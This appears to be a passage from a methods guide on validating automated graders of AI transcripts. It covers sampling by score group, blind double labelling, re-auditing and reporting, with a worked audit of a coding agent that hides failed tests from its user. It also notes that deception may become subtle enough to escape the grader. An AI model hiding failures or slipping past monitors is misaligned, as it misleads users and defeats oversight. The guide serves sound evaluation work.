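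### Oversampling by score, behaviour and model

If the main result is the share of transcripts above a threshold, transcripts that score just above or below it are worth extra human labels. On a 1–10 scale with a threshold of 7, the developer could treat scores of 5–6 and 7–8 as separate groups, sample them at several times the rate of the lowest scores, and then weight the results to correct for the uneven sampling.

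The developer also needs a separate check for each behaviour with its own published rate. Kim cites a study of empathic communication in which a model's weighted kappa with experts ranged from 0.17 to 0.86 across 21 aspects.

Kim also calculates how many fewer human labels a developer needs when sampling some aspects more heavily than others. Suppose there are 500 items for each of two aspects, and the grader's scores explain 80% of the variance in human ratings on the first and 30% on the second. To match the precision of 200 human ratings used without a grader, the most efficient design needs 33 labels on the first aspect and 61 on the second. A poor design, with 150 and 45, needs twice as many in total. But in the cases Kim examined, the most efficient design needed at most about 13% fewer labels than sampling both aspects at the same rate. That reduction applies when the aspects are combined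 into one average. If each aspect has its own published figure, each needs enough labels to support it.

Once someone has read a long transcript, labelling it for five behaviours takes little more effort than labelling it for one. An audit of several behaviours can therefore save reading time by using one random sample of transcripts that scored low on every behaviour as the low group for all of them. Only the middle and high groups need a separate sample for each behaviour.

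Each target model needs its own labels too, because a grader can be much better at assessing one model than another. To compare two models, the developer should draw scenarios at random and label both models' responses to them.

### How people should read the items

Human auditors shouldn't see the grader's score, its explanation, the score group or the name of the model. An auditor who sees a plausible explanation before judging the item may accept it, which would raise agreement with the grader without making the grader any better.

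The developer should also shuffle the score groups together, in a different order for each reader. A borderline transcript may seem mild after ten blatant failures and serious after ten harmless conversations. Reading one score group at a time could therefore create false differences between the groups, and readers could soon guess what the grader had decided. Even with shuffling, readers may get used to finding problems and start to see more of them, because bad transcripts are overrepresented in the sample. With 200, 50 and 50 labels from the three groups, about 19% of the transcripts would be bad, compared with 3.7% in the population. With little extra work, the developer can check whether a reader's standard has drifted by showing a few transcripts twice, far apart.

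At least two people should label each item independently before they discuss it, and they need an "unclear" option with written instructions for when to use it. The second reading protects the estimated failure rate from one person's mistakes. If a single reader wrongly called 0.5% of good transcripts bad, the estimated number of bad transcripts in the example population would rise by about 48, in addition to the 374 that are actually bad.

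Having a second person read only the items on which the first reader and the grader disagree saves money, but it biases the results in the grader's favour, because the second reading can remove disagreements but never add any. If the developer can't afford two readings of every item, the second reader should also read a random sample of the items on which the grader and the first reader agreed, and the analysis should weight that sample to represent all such items.

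### When to audit again

An audit needs new labels when the target model, the set of scenarios or the definition of the behaviour changes. If the definition changes, the old transcripts need new labels too.

Checking a new grader or a revised prompt takes less work because the developer can reuse the human labels and the original selection probabilities. Neither depends on the new grader, even if an earlier grader's scores determined the probabilities. The developer can run the new grader on the same labelled transcripts and apply the original weights. The result may be less precise, since the score groups suited the old grader, but it stays valid as long as nobody used those labels to tune the new one. This is harder to guarantee with every revision, so it makes sense to replace some of the labelled transcripts each time.

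Between audits, the developer can watch the distribution of scores, which requires no human labeling. A sudden change is a good reason to label more transcripts, but a stable distribution doesn't prove that the grader still works, because the scores might not change if the model's deception became subtler.

### What to report

A reader can judge an agreement figure, and often recalculate it, if the developer publishes the following:

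- The selection rule, including who or what excluded any items, and which labels the developer used for tuning.
- Each group's size and the number of labels in it, which together give the selection probabilities.
- The distribution of the grader's scores in the sample and in the population, for each behaviour and model.
- The full table of human and grader labels for each group, with unclear and disputed items counted separately.
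- Weighted and unweighted versions of the main figures. A large gap between them shows how much the choice of items matters.
- Intervals that take the sampling design into account, and an upper limit for any group in which people found no errors.
- The number of readers per item, what they could see, and how often they agreed with one another.

In one case with 100 labels and ten score groups, Liu and colleagues found that ordinary 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 86% of the time. Merging groups that have just two or three labels often helps, but the developer should decide whether to merge them before seeing the results.

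### An audit plan for a rare behaviour

Suppose a developer wants to report how often a coding agent hides a failed test from its user. The agent has completed 20,000 different tasks. The grader scores each transcript from 1 to 10 and flags those that score 7 or more, which gives a raw rate of 1.5%. The developer has the resources to label 800 transcripts, with two readers for each. At six minutes per reading, that takes 160 hours.

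The developer has already tuned the prompt and threshold on 100 labeled transcripts from other tasks. Those labels also give rough guesses for the share of bad transcripts at each score.

| Score | Transcripts | Guessed share bad | Labels | Chance of selection | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 18,400 | 0.3% | 500 | 2.7% | 36.8 |
| 3–4 | 900 | 3% | 80 | 8.9% | 11.3 |
| 5–6 | 400 | 25% | 100 | 25% | 4.0 |
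| 7–8 | 180 | 60% | 70 | 39% | 2.6 |
| 9–10 | 120 | 90% | 50 | 42% | 2.4 |

Neyman allocation would give about 552, 84, 95, 48 and 20 labels. The developer moves some from the lowest group to the two highest because the report will also include the grader's precision. The rest of the plan is as follows:

1. Before anyone reads a transcript, the developer records the groups, the number of labels for each and the random seed, then draws the sample.
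2. Both readers get all 800 transcripts, shuffled separately and without scores or explanations. They label each one as bad, good or unclear.
3. A third person, who also can't see the grader's verdict, settles disagreements between the readers. The developer keeps the original labels and calculates the failure rate twice, once with every unresolved case counted as bad and once with every one counted as good.
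4. The main result is the weighted human failure rate. The grader's raw rate appears next to it, with sensitivity, precision and the full table for each group.

If the guesses are right, the estimated failure rate will be about 2.0%, with a standard error of 0.26 percentage points. A simple random sample would need about 2,800 labels to match that standard error. Estimated sensitivity will be about 54%, with a standard error of 7 points, and estimated precision about 72%, with a standard error of 4 points.

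Even if the guess of 0.3% is right, readers have a 22% chance of finding nothing bad among the 500 lowest-scoring transcripts. In that case the developer reports an upper limit of 0.6% for the group, or about 110 transcripts. If the other groups turn out as expected, the grader's sensitivity is between 48% and 63%, and the report gives that range instead of 63% alone.
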